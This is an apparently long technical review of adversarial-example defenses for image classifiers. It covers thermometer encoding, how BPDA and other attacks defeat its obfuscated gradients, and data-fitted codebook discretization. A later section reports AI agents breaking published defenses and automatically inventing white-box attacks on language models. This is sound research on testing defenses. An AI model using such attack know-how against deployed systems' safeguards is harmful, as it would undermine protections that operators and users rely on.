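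The most damaging examples against an adversarially trained one-hot network came from a second network with the same design and training. LS-PGA left the target with 67.83% accuracy when it used the target's own gradients and 60.02% when it used the other network's. A difference in architecture therefore can't explain why the target's own gradients produced the weaker attack.

Extra attack steps helped less than they should have against the encoded networks. With ordinary training, going from one step to seven cut the unencoded network's accuracy from 46.15% to 1.66%, but on both encoded networks the one-step attack did slightly better than the multi-step LS-PGA. After adversarial training, the extra steps lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points on the encoded networks, compared with 18 on the unencoded one.

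These signs lower the upper bound on robust accuracy but don't establish its true value. After the transfer attacks, it was still possible that thermometer encoding helped on CIFAR-10, since 67.43% is well above 50.0%. But the designers' own tables left the 79.16% figure without support.

### Digits, house numbers and a hundred classes

The designers ran the attack for 40 steps with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, and for ten steps with a budget of 0.047 (12/255) on SVHN. For CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, they kept the CIFAR-10 attack settings. They trained every network in the table adversarially, using only adversarial images for MNIST and SVHN and a mixture of clean and adversarial images for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figures come from the workshop version. Each transfer attack was generated on an adversarially trained network without the encoding.

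| Dataset | Input | Clean | White-box attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Unencoded | 98.67% | 93.30% | 95.43% |
| MNIST | Rounded | 98.75% | 94.23% | 95.27% |
| MNIST | One-hot | 98.61% | 94.30% | 96.87% |
| MNIST | Thermometer | 99.03% | 94.02% | 97.05% |
| SVHN | Unencoded | 94.79% | 59.63% | 46.77% |
| SVHN | One-hot | 95.12% | 87.34% | 43.40% |
| SVHN | Thermometer | 97.74% | 94.77% | 48.67% |
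| CIFAR-100 | Unencoded | 64.46% | 6.02% | 11.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | One-hot | 66.54% | 23.35% | 42.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | Thermometer | 68.44% | 26.85% | 41.97% |

The MNIST results look sound, but the gains are small. The 94.30% in the abstract is for the one-hot code. The thermometer code did slightly worse, and plain rounding did about as well as either. White-box attacks were stronger than transfer attacks throughout, as they should be. Without adversarial training, every encoded network fell to 0% accuracy on MNIST, so the encodings alone gave no protection on the dataset that suits them best. It therefore seems doubtful that the same encodings gave 50% on photographs.

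The apparent gain was largest on SVHN, where the thermometer code added 35 percentage points to the unencoded network's accuracy under the white-box attack. Under the transfer attack it added two points, and the one-hot code did worse than no encoding. SVHN also showed the worst warning sign, since one network that LS-PGA could fool on only 5% of images misclassified more than half under the transfer attack.

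But the unencoded SVHN network fails the same test, with 59.63% accuracy under PGD and 46.77% under transfer. The encoding therefore can't be the only cause, and the SVHN attacks in general may have been flawed, for example by using too few steps. The gap between the two accuracies was 13 points without encoding and 46 with the thermometer code.

The CIFAR-100 results show no such reversal, but the comparison between the encoded networks and the baseline is still weak because adversarial training barely helped the baseline. It was only 6.02% accurate under attack, compared with 0% for an unencoded network with ordinary training.

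On CIFAR-10, training on the mixture of clean and adversarial images raised the thermometer network's clean accuracy from 89.88% to 92.32% but cut its accuracy under LS-PGA from 79.16% to 65.67%.

### The number of levels

Buckman and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with between four and 64 levels. The transfer attack again uses an unencoded, adversarially trained network. The last column gives the lower of the two accuracies under attack, which robust accuracy can't exceed.

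| Thermometer levels | Clean | LS-PGA | Transfer attack | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.47% | 61.88% | 72.96% | 61.88% |
| 8 | 85.17% | 67.23% | 71.11% | 67.23% |
| 16 | 89.88% | 79.16% | 67.96% | 67.96% |
| 32 | 90.30% | 72.91% | 59.32% | 59.32% |
| 64 | 89.95% | 69.37% | 51.82% | 51.82% |

They concluded that using fewer levels reduces clean accuracy, because the image loses information, but increases robustness, because a perturbation is less likely to push a pixel out of a wide bucket. Their transfer results fit this well, but their LS-PGA results do not, since accuracy was highest with 16 levels and 17 points lower with four.

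The transfer attack beats the white-box attack, LS-PGA, only at 16 levels and above, so the warning sign is absent at four and eight levels. Using the stronger attack at each setting shrinks the advantage of 16 levels over eight from 12 points to less than one. Most of the peak at 16 levels, the setting behind the paper's main result, is therefore probably due to LS-PGA performing especially badly there. At 64 levels the upper bound on accuracy under attack is 51.82%, close to what Mądry and colleagues reported with no encoding.

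One-hot networks followed a similar pattern. Their accuracy under LS-PGA rose from 59.59% at four levels to 67.83% at 16, where their accuracy under the transfer attack was 61.92%. At 64 levels, accuracy was nearly equal under the two attacks, at 65.63% and 65.77%.

On MNIST, the thermometer network's accuracy under LS-PGA rose slightly with more levels, from 92.62% with four to 94.62% with 64. This rise is easier to explain if the protection comes from steps that the first layer learns, because more levels let it place those steps more precisely. If wide buckets provided the protection, one would expect accuracy to fall. Buckman and colleagues also set the bucket boundaries at percentiles of the pixel values, instead of spacing them evenly, and saw no significant change on MNIST.

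### How far a logit can move

The published settings suggest one reason LS-PGA did so badly on CIFAR-10. Buckman and colleagues report taking seven steps with a step size of 0.01. The following calculation uses only those settings but is not in their paper.

If each step changes a logit by 0.01, seven steps change it by at most 0.07. With two reachable buckets, one logit goes down while the other goes up, so the gap between them changes by at most 0.14. The gap starts as the difference between two standard normal draws, which has a standard deviation of √2. A color value can change its bucket only if its gap starts below 0.14, and the probability of that is

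$$P\big(|u_a - u_b| < 0.14\big) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.14}{\sqrt{2}}\right) - 1 \approx 0.08$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At most about 8% of color values could leave the bucket in which the random start had put them. About half of those would already be in the more harmful bucket, which leaves roughly 4% for the attack to improve. In the earlier example, with logits of 0.5 and −0.3, the gap would shrink from 0.8 to 0.66, and the color value would stay in bucket 8. The logits would need 40 steps just to draw level.

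The calculation assumes that the attack uses the sign of the gradient, as PGD normally does. The update rule printed in the workshop paper uses the gradient itself, which would change the logits even more slowly. A logit would move by more than 0.01 in a step only if the slope of the loss for a single bit were greater than 4, which is very unlikely when an image has 3,072 color values.

With these settings, LS-PGA would do little more than move each color value at random into one of its two reachable buckets. Adversarial training would then be close to training on noisy images, which is much easier. This would explain why the designers saw encoded networks become robust earlier in training than unencoded ones on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It would also explain why encoded networks lost unusually little clean accuracy from adversarial training. On SVHN, the thermometer network lost 0.13 percentage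 points, while the unencoded network lost 3.11.

The attack was much less constrained on MNIST. Forty steps can change the gap between two logits by 0.8, and a black or white pixel has five reachable buckets, so its two largest logits tend to start closer together. About two thirds of these pixels could change buckets, which is consistent with accuracy falling to 0% on MNIST without adversarial training.

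The temperature is another problem. Buckman and colleagues' formula multiplies it by 1.2 at each step, so it rises, although they write that it decays. Starting at 1, it reaches 3.6 after seven steps and about 1,470 after 40. In the example, the final weights of the two buckets would be 0.55 and 0.45. If the temperature had fallen at the same rate, they would have been 0.91 and 0.09. With the rising temperature, the attack would compute its last gradients for half-set bits that no real image produces, just before converting everything back into whole codes.

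A rising temperature also weakens the designers' evidence that 40 steps were enough. They plotted the size of the gradient during an attack on one MNIST image, and it vanished at around 40 steps, as the loss leveled off. If they measured the gradient with respect to the logits, the temperature alone would have shrunk it more than a thousandfold by then.

The experiments may well not have used these settings. The printed pseudocode for LS-PGA computes each new blend of codes from the previous blend and never uses the updated logits, so it would ignore the gradient. The program used for the results must have differed from the pseudocode, and may also have had a different step size or temperature rule. LS-PGA also beat discrete gradient ascent every time, which would be unlikely if the attack hardly moved.

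Rakin, He and colleagues (2018) partly checked these results in *Blind Pre-Processing*. They proposed a defense that transforms the pixels before thermometer encoding and hides this transformation from the attacker, and they tested plain thermometer encoding for comparison. They say they used the thermometer paper's attack parameters, but they list a step size of 1, which is a hundred times larger. With steps that large, every pixel can change buckets. On SVHN, after ten attack steps, their thermometer network was 48.02% accurate with ordinary training and 95.02% with adversarial training, compared with 56.37% and 94.77% in the original experiments.

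A tiny step can't be the whole explanation, because a network trained against LS-PGA resisted it almost completely even when the attack had plenty of room to change the input. Networks trained on FGSM examples similarly withstood FGSM but fell to PGD. Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy of about 80% against LS-PGA. Their own attack reduced that network's accuracy to 30%, and reduced accuracy to 0% when thermometer encoding was used alone. They call LS-PGA comparatively weak and argue that training against it left the network unable to withstand stronger attacks.

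Buckman and colleagues varied the step size on MNIST, with little effect on accuracy. Thermometer networks were 93.74% accurate with a step of 1.0 and 93.88% with a step of 0.001, and keeping the temperature constant gave 93.75%. At the smaller step, only about 9% of black and white pixels could have changed buckets. These results are weaker evidence of robustness than they look, because they apparently trained a new network for each setting and attacked it with the same setting. The results may still reflect real robustness on MNIST, where the trained first layer responds in nearly the same way to every bucket that a black or white pixel can reach, so a randomly chosen bucket does about as much harm as a carefully chosen one. There is no reason to expect the same on CIFAR-10, where pixel values are spread over the whole range.

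### Beyond the training budget

Buckman and colleagues also attacked their MNIST networks with larger budgets than the 0.3 used in training. The encoded networks stayed robust up to 0.3, but their accuracy collapsed immediately above it, while the unencoded network's accuracy declined more gradually. They acknowledged this as a weakness of discretization, explaining that the same nonlinearity that lets a network become robust to the attacks used in training makes its behavior unpredictable on attacks beyond those.

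Rakin and colleagues give figures for thermometer encoding with adversarial training:

| Budget on MNIST | Accuracy under LS-PGA |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.52% |
| 0.2 | 96.85% |
| 0.3 | 94.02% |
| 0.4 | 82.64% |
| 0.5 | 38.08% |

The value at 0.3 matches the original paper to the second decimal, as does the clean accuracy of 99.03%, so they probably copied both.

One would expect this collapse from steps that the first layer has learned. Training at 0.3 penalizes any change in the response to pixel values between 0 and 0.3, but the training loss is the same whether the response jumps at 0.31 or at 0.5. If it jumps at 0.31, a budget only slightly larger than 0.3 lets the attacker move every black pixel past the jump. The collapse is not a sign of a shattered gradient, which tends to keep measured accuracy high as the budget grows.

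Buckman and colleagues also plotted the nonlinearity directly. They moved an MNIST image along a straight line through an adversarial example and beyond it, and recorded the predicted probability of each digit. The resulting curves consisted mostly of straight pieces for an unencoded network but were jagged for a thermometer network. The designers had wanted this effect, but it also makes gradient attacks less reliable.

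The last row of the table shows on its own that LS-PGA is a weak attack. A budget of 0.5 can turn every digit into the same gray square, so a classifier can do no better than guess the most common digit, which is right about 11% of the time. Under LS-PGA, Rakin and colleagues measured an accuracy of 38.08% for thermometer encoding and 97.88% for their own defense with adversarial training. Their LS-PGA took only seven steps on MNIST, but each step had a size of 1, and against the thermometer network it still failed to find a successful attack that existed for at least 27% of the test images.

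## Independent attacks on thermometer encoding

In February 2018, before ICLR took place, Athalye and colleagues published attacks on the defenses in nine of its accepted papers. They chose defenses that were argued to be robust against white-box attackers but offered no certificates, including thermometer encoding. Seven of the nine relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defense's design inevitably deprives the attacker of a useful gradient.

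Some of the seven defenses use randomness, so the gradient changes every time the attacker computes it. Others run such long computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Thermometer encoding shatters the gradient because the derivative of its bits with respect to the pixel value is zero or undefined.

Backpropagation still gives the slope of the loss with respect to every bit, so only the slope of the encoding itself is missing. Athalye and colleagues approximate that slope with a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

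### Treating rounding as the identity

BPDA is simplest when the defense first passes the image through a function g whose output is close to its input. Rounding is such a function. Over a range of many buckets, the rounded value rises by as much as the pixel does, so its average slope is 1 even though its slope at almost every point is 0. The attacker uses the 1. If f is the classifier behind the rounding step, the gradient at an image x̂ is approximately

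$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker rounds the image, runs the classifier on the result, backpropagates to the rounded pixels, and applies that gradient to the original pixels as if they had not been rounded.

The three-pixel cat from earlier, (0.55, 0.45, 0.75), rounds to (1, 0, 1) and gets a score of 3. The gradient of the loss with respect to the rounded pixels is about (−0.09, 0.14, −0.05). Ordinary backpropagation would multiply these numbers by zero, but BPDA passes them on unchanged. Their signs are (−1, +1, −1), so a step of 0.1 gives (0.45, 0.55, 0.65), which rounds to (0, 1, 1), and the classifier's output changes to "dog". The safer image (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) gets the same gradient, but the step takes it to (0.8, 0.2, 0.7), which still rounds to (1, 0, 1). BPDA fails on this image because changing each pixel by at most 0.1 can't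 produce an adversarial example.

BPDA with the identity function is older than these defenses. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described it in 2013 as the straight-through estimator, a way to train networks whose units are either on or off. Athalye and colleagues also used it against another of the nine papers, in which Guo and colleagues defended ImageNet classifiers by transforming the photographs first. It defeated two of the transformations, JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, which is a form of rounding.

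### A substitute for the thermometer code

The identity function doesn't fit thermometer encoding, which turns one number into a whole row of bits. The general form of BPDA allows any substitute. The attacker takes the layer that has no useful slope, finds a differentiable function that roughly imitates it, and uses the real layer on the forward pass and the imitation's slope on the backward pass. For bit j of a code with k levels, Athalye and colleagues give the substitute

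$$\hat{t}_j(x) = \min\big(\max(x - j/k,\ 0),\ 1\big)$$

This is the distance by which the pixel exceeds threshold j, or zero if it doesn't. For a pixel at 0.66 and ten levels, the values are:

| Threshold | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope of the real bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
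| Substitute | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope of the substitute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Athalye and colleagues write that the real code is the floor of the substitute, with each value rounded down to a whole number. This is wrong because all ten values are below 1 and would round down to 0. The formula should use the ceiling, which rounds up and gives 1111110000.

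A floor would be correct for a steeper substitute, min(max(kx − j + 1, 0), 1), which rises from 0 to 1 between one threshold and the next. For 0.66 it gives six 1s, then 0.6, then three 0s, which round down to the right code. So the misprint may be in the formula rather than in the word "floor", and the program behind the results may have used something like the steeper version.

The two versions give the attacker different information. With the printed one, the slope for the pixel is the sum of the slopes for all the bits that are currently 1:

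$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \approx \sum_{j/k \,<\, x} \frac{\partial L}{\partial t_j}$$

With a budget of 0.05, the pixel at 0.66 can move between 0.61 and 0.71. Only the seventh bit, whose threshold is 0.7, can change, and the sum excludes it. The attacker therefore uses six fixed bits to predict the effect of the seventh. This works if brightening the pixel has a similar effect at every gray level, which is roughly what the designers hoped the thermometer code would encourage.

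The printed substitute can also fail. In the earlier example with four buckets, the thermometer weights were 0, 3 and −2. Suppose a pixel sits at 0.7, the budget is 0.1, and the attacker wants to raise the first layer's output. The pixel exceeds the first two thresholds, whose weights sum to 3. Because this sum is positive, an attacker using the printed substitute brightens the pixel. The pixel then crosses 0.75, and the output falls from 3 to 1. The weights now sum to 1, which is still positive, so the next step doesn't undo the mistake. The steeper substitute would have used only the weight of −2 and avoided the error.

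Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong and that it often needs more steps than an attack with true gradients. Across the nine papers, they ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. The original evaluation of thermometer encoding on CIFAR-10 used seven steps.

### Keeping the real encoding in the forward pass

A simpler attack would replace the encoding with the substitute on both passes, making the whole model differentiable so that ordinary PGD could run on it. Athalye and colleagues found that this was many times less effective against thermometer encoding. It didn't work at all against PixelDefend, another of the nine defenses, which uses a generative model to clean up images.

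This is because the network has only ever received 0s and 1s. For a pixel at 0.66, the ten real bits add up to 6, while the substitute values add up to 1.86. If the first layer weighted all the bits equally, that pixel would contribute less than a third of its usual signal. An attacker who uses the substitute in the forward pass computes gradients for a network in a state that no image can produce, and a perturbation that raises the loss there may have no effect on the real model.

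When the forward pass uses the real encoding, every later layer has the same values it would have for a real image. The gradient is therefore exact back to the bits, and only the derivative of the bits with respect to the pixels is approximate. The attacker can also check after each step whether the real classifier's prediction has changed.

LS-PGA, by contrast, runs blended codes forward for as long as it searches, which is probably one more reason for its weakness.

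### Results on CIFAR-10

Complete source code for thermometer encoding wasn't available at the time, so Athalye and colleagues wrote their own implementation. They reproduced the accuracies under LS-PGA that Buckman and colleagues had reported, then attacked the same networks with BPDA. The table shows accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

| Network | Under LS-PGA | Under the attack by Athalye and colleagues |
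|---|---|---|
| Thermometer, ordinary training | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer, trained against LS-PGA | 80% | 30% |
| Unencoded, trained against PGD | n/a | 47% |

(The unencoded network has no step function, so its figure comes from ordinary PGD.)

Without adversarial training, the encoding gave no protection. Accuracy was 1% even at a perturbation budget of 0.015, about half the usual one. If the network had the designers' 16 levels and pixel values are spread evenly, a perturbation of that size can push only about half of the pixels across a threshold. The encoding would block changes to the rest, but this made no difference, which fits the earlier calculation that larger jumps in the pixels that do cross cancel the benefit.

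The adversarially trained network retained 30% accuracy, less than it would have had without the encoding. The unencoded network that Athalye and colleagues tested retained 47%, and the earlier version of their paper reports 50% for adversarial training alone.

Two of the nine papers didn't rely on obfuscated gradients, and both were about adversarial training. One was the defense by Mądry and colleagues. The other, cascade adversarial training, generates some of its examples on a previously trained network and had much weaker results, with about 15% accuracy at a budget of 0.015. In their ICML talk that summer, Athalye and colleagues said they had not been able to break Mądry and colleagues' defense on CIFAR-10 at all, and suggested it as a challenge for others.

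### Training against a weak attack

Adversarial training worked less well with thermometer encoding than without it, and Athalye and colleagues attribute this to LS-PGA, the attack used in training. Its perturbations were so weak that the encoded network could reach a low loss without becoming robust to the adversarial examples that BPDA later found. Networks trained on FGSM examples had similarly remained vulnerable to PGD.

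In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defenses from leading conferences, although the designers of nearly all of them had already tried some form of adaptive attack. Many of the papers had combined a new defense with adversarial training, and many of these combinations turned out less robust than adversarial training alone.

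The k-winners-take-all defense closely resembles thermometer encoding. It replaces a network's usual activation functions with a rule that keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change in the image can change which values are kept and make the network's output jump. The designers intended these jumps to frustrate gradient attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoothed gradient by testing 20,000 small perturbations of the input, then used it to run PGD for 100 steps. The attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 50.0% to 0.16%.

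The diagnosis is convincing but incomplete, because the two networks being compared differ in two ways. The network that scored 30% uses the encoding and was trained against LS-PGA, while the one that scored 47% does neither. Training an encoded network against BPDA would separate the two effects. If it reached 47% or more, the weak training attack would explain the whole gap. If it stayed near 30%, the encoding itself would be harmful.

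The 30% is also surprisingly high. With the designers' published step size, LS-PGA is little better than random noise, and one would expect training on random noise to give almost no robustness at this budget. Perhaps LS-PGA in Athalye and colleagues' implementation moved pixels further than the published settings allow. Or perhaps the network was less robust than 30%, and BPDA with an imperfect substitute missed some adversarial examples.

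### Refuting a claim and measuring robustness

BPDA's inaccurate gradients don't invalidate its results, because anyone can check the altered images on the real classifier, including the encoding. The 0% result therefore shows that the network with ordinary training had no robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget.

BPDA also refuted the 80% claim. For at least half of the test images, it found an adversarial example where LS-PGA had found none. The 30% figure is only an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that no method can. In their talk, they said that the purpose of evaluating a defense is to fail to show that it is wrong.

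The 47% for the unencoded network is also an upper bound, so the gap between the two networks isn't proved. It would disappear only if the unencoded network's true robust accuracy were 30% or less. That now looks very unlikely, because researchers have spent years attacking Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 defense, and the lowest robust accuracy RobustBench lists for it is 44.04%, less than two points below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured.

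Two other groups attacked thermometer encoding with methods that don't require choosing a substitute for the encoding function. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) uses up to four substitute networks to find adversarial examples for the thermometer network that Athalye and colleagues trained. *NATTACK* (2019) uses no gradients from the target. It searches for a probability distribution over altered images from which a random draw is likely to fool the classifier. Its thirteen targets include thermometer encoding with and without adversarial training.

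Athalye and colleagues showed their results to the designers of all the defenses they attacked. In the paper, they thank Aurko Roy, one of the four designers of thermometer encoding, and others for discussing the defenses with them. They also released their code so others could check whether they had implemented each defense correctly.

When a paper reported results on both MNIST and a harder dataset, they attacked only the harder one, so this round of attacks didn't test the designers' MNIST result for thermometer encoding, 94% at a budget of 0.3. The substitute as printed would also have worked poorly on MNIST, where most of the pixels in an image are black. A black pixel exceeds no threshold, so all its slopes are zero, and the attack can't brighten it unless a random starting point has already done so.

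### Where the records stand

Buckman and colleagues' figure of 79.16% would still be the record today. In April 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Bartoldson and colleagues published this result in 2024, using a large network adversarially trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first in June 2026. Robust accuracy took about six years to rise from Mądry and colleagues' 44.04% to 73.71%.

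BPDA determined which network ranked first. MeanSparse adds an operation that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. With this operation, Bartoldson and colleagues' network scored 75.28% in AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of four attacks. Bunzel gives this figure for the most robust model. When the testers used BPDA to replace the operation's gradient, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the same network without MeanSparse. The accuracy of another network with MeanSparse fell from 72.08% to 68.94%.

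The leaderboard's rule against zero gradients excludes thermometer encoding. As a rough comparison, 92 of the 98 defended models listed there have a robust accuracy above 30%.

### Attacks by AI agents

BPDA needs someone to notice that a gradient is missing and to think of a good replacement. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy had worked on all thirteen of their targets. Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated part of the work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). Their program searches for the combination of reusable attack components that works best on a given defense. On ten of the 24 defenses they tested, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack.

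In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the code of published defenses and asked them to produce adversarial examples. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from 46 research papers, including the thermometer encoding paper, as well as 24 defenses from a self-study course, which have much cleaner code. An agent counts as breaking a defense if it cuts accuracy to less than half of the clean accuracy.

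The agents worked in four stages, much as a human attacker would. They first had to get the defended model running, then make it differentiable, then try FGSM, and finally extend that to PGD. The best agent on the research code, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got through them as follows:

| Stage | Research defenses completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
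| One-step attack (FGSM) | 13 |
| Multi-step attack (PGD) | 11 |

When an agent got a model running but couldn't make it differentiable, the cause was nearly always a non-differentiable step with no obvious replacement. Discretization creates this obstacle. In one case the agent wrote its own gradient for such a step, as BPDA requires, but the gradient was the sum of the input pixels, which was nonzero but didn't indicate where the adversarial examples were. Agents that had a misleading gradient like this never worked out how to fix it.

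The agents broke none of the 16 defenses written for TensorFlow 1, an old version of Google's machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Giving them the paper in which human researchers had already broken a defense didn't help much.

It isn't clear how thermometer encoding fared, because Carlini and colleagues list their results by code repository and label four entries only "Obfuscated Gradients". These entries probably come from the code that Athalye and colleagues released, and thermometer encoding is probably one of them. The agents broke two of the four, reducing accuracy on one from 94.7% to 0%. On another, accuracy stayed at 88.4%.

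Newer models soon did better. By the time Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented *AutoAdvExBench* at ICML that July, Claude Opus 4 alone had broken 30% of the research defenses, and a combination of agents had broken 37% of them and 87% of the course exercises.

By March 2026, agents were also inventing attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), they repeatedly modified and tested white-box attacks on language models without human involvement, and the resulting algorithms outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods in the comparison. The paper recommends this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defense.

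## Experiments with codebooks fitted to the data

Thermometer encoding and plain rounding both divide the range of pixel values evenly, whatever the images look like. Chen and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Google asked whether levels fitted to the data would work better.

They illustrate the problem with single-pixel images. In class 0 the pixel is always close to 0.6, and in class 1 it is close to 1. Rounding to 0 or 1 sets the pixel to 1 in every image, so the classifier can't tell the classes apart even without an attack. If the two levels are 0.6 and 1 instead, the threshold between them is 0.8, and an attacker has to change the pixel by about 0.2 to move an image into the other class.

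A third evenly spaced level would also have worked in this example. With levels at 0, 0.5 and 1, the upper threshold is 0.75, and class 0 is safe from changes smaller than about 0.15. Fitting the levels to the data gives a slightly wider margin with fewer levels.

A codebook is a fixed set of allowed colors, called codewords. The defense replaces each pixel with the nearest codeword. In a color image, a codeword is a whole color made up of three numbers, whereas plain rounding treats red, green and blue separately. Rounding each channel to eight levels allows 512 colors, spread evenly over all possible colors, including many that photographs rarely contain.

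Chen and colleagues want a codebook to have separability, meaning that its codewords lie far apart. A pixel exactly on a codeword still maps to it after any change smaller than half the distance to the nearest other codeword. They also want representativity, meaning that some classifier can still be accurate on the discretized images. These aims conflict because adding codewords preserves more of the image but leaves less space between them.

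### Picking the most frequent colors

The main algorithm pools all the pixels in the training images. It makes the most frequent color a codeword, deletes every pixel within distance r of that color, and repeats until it has k codewords. The general version can also count similar colors when estimating a color's frequency, but Chen and colleagues used exact counts.

Take an invented dataset of 100 gray pixels:

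| Pixel value | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels | 40 | 25 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

With k = 3 and r = 0.2, the algorithm first picks 0 and deletes the 69 pixels from 0 to 0.2. This removes 0.1, the second most common value, before it can become a codeword. The algorithm then picks 0.6, the most common value left, and deletes the pixels from 0.4 to 0.8. Three of the four remaining pixels are at 1.0, so 1.0 is the last codeword.

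The thresholds for the codebook {0, 0.6, 1} are 0.3 and 0.8, and few pixels have values near these. An attacker with a budget of 0.08 can change the codeword of only two pixels, compared with 11 for the evenly spaced codebook {0, 0.5, 1}. With a budget of 0.12, the attacker can change 12 pixels with the fitted codebook and 11 with the evenly spaced one. Fitting the codebook helps only while the sparse regions around the thresholds are wide compared with the budget.

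### Minimizing the total distance

The second algorithm, k-medoids, is a standard clustering method. It starts from k randomly chosen pixels and tries to reduce the total distance from all pixels to their nearest codewords:

$$\text{cost}(C) = \sum_{p} \min_{c \in C} d(p, c)$$

The algorithm tries replacing each codeword with each of the other pixels, and keeps the replacement if it reduces the total distance between the pixels and their nearest codewords. Chen and colleagues measured distance by adding up the differences in red, green and blue, and found that other distance measures gave similar results. They also tried the better-known k-means algorithm, which did worse.

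This cost does not penalize codewords for being close together. On the invented pixels, the codebook {0, 0.6, 1} has a cost of 5.1, and replacing 1 with 0.1 lowers it to 3.3. The new codebook represents the data better but is far easier to attack. Its first threshold, 0.05, lies between the two most common pixel values, so an attacker with a budget of 0.08 can change the codewords of 67 pixels.

### A smooth substitute for the codebook

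To attack the codebooks with BPDA, Chen and colleagues ran the real discretization forward. For the backward pass they used a blend of all the codewords, weighted by how close each one is to the pixel:

$$g(x) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \, e^{-\alpha \|x - c_t\|}}{\sum_{t=1}^{k} e^{-\alpha \|x - c_t\|}}$$

The constant α sets how heavily the blend weights the nearest codeword. As α grows, g approaches the real discretization, and its slope approaches zero everywhere except near the thresholds. With codewords at 0 and 1 and α = 10, the value used for MNIST, the slope is 5 at the threshold, 0.35 at a pixel value of 0.3 and 0.0009 at 0. With α = 1,000, the slope at 0 would be so small that a computer would store it as zero, and the attack would again have no gradient to use there.

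On MNIST this substitute probably gives the same attack as the identity function. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, and for gray codewords g never decreases as x increases, so using g can shrink a component but not reverse its sign. The same holds for plain rounding of color images, because each channel is rounded separately.

With a codebook of whole colors, making a pixel redder can pull the blend toward a codeword that also has more green, so the substitute can change the direction of the attack. Chen and colleagues set α to 0.1 for color images. If that value assumes a scale from 0 to 255, a codeword 16 units farther from the pixel than the nearest codeword gets about a fifth of the nearest one's weight.

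### Results on five datasets

Chen and colleagues tested one network with ordinary training and one with adversarial training on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet. Mądry and colleagues had trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Chen and colleagues first tested each trained network with the codebook placed in front of it. On every dataset except ImageNet, they then trained the networks further on discretized images and tested them again.

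The attacks took 100 steps on MNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. On ImageNet they took ten steps against the adversarially trained network but only one against the other network. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, for codebooks chosen by frequency. The codebooks have two codewords for MNIST and 300 for the other datasets.

| Dataset and training | Budget | No codebook | Codebook added | Codebook and retraining |
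|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.3 | 99.17% / 0.00% | 98.81% / 75.35% | 99.15% / 80.91% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.3 | 98.40% / 92.72% | 98.17% / 97.24% | 98.56% / 92.80% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 2/255 | 95.01% / 4.20% | 91.30% / 7.60% | 94.40% / 20.50% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 8/255 | 87.25% / 45.50% | 87.30% / 46.90% | 86.80% / 46.60% |
| GTSRB, ordinary | 8/255 | 97.35% / 7.83% | 96.80% / 16.22% | 96.84% / 17.08% |
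| GTSRB, adversarial | 8/255 | 94.11% / 74.34% | 93.96% / 75.31% | 94.78% / 76.18% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 1/255 | 94.50% / 27.50% | 89.30% / 34.80% | not tested |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 4/255 | 96.40% / 5.20% | 94.20% / 14.10% | not tested |

On MNIST, two codewords raised an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 75.35% at the full budget of 0.3, without any retraining. Fitting the codewords to the data did not help. Plain rounding to two levels gave 75.39%, because both fitting algorithms choose codewords at or near 0 and 1.

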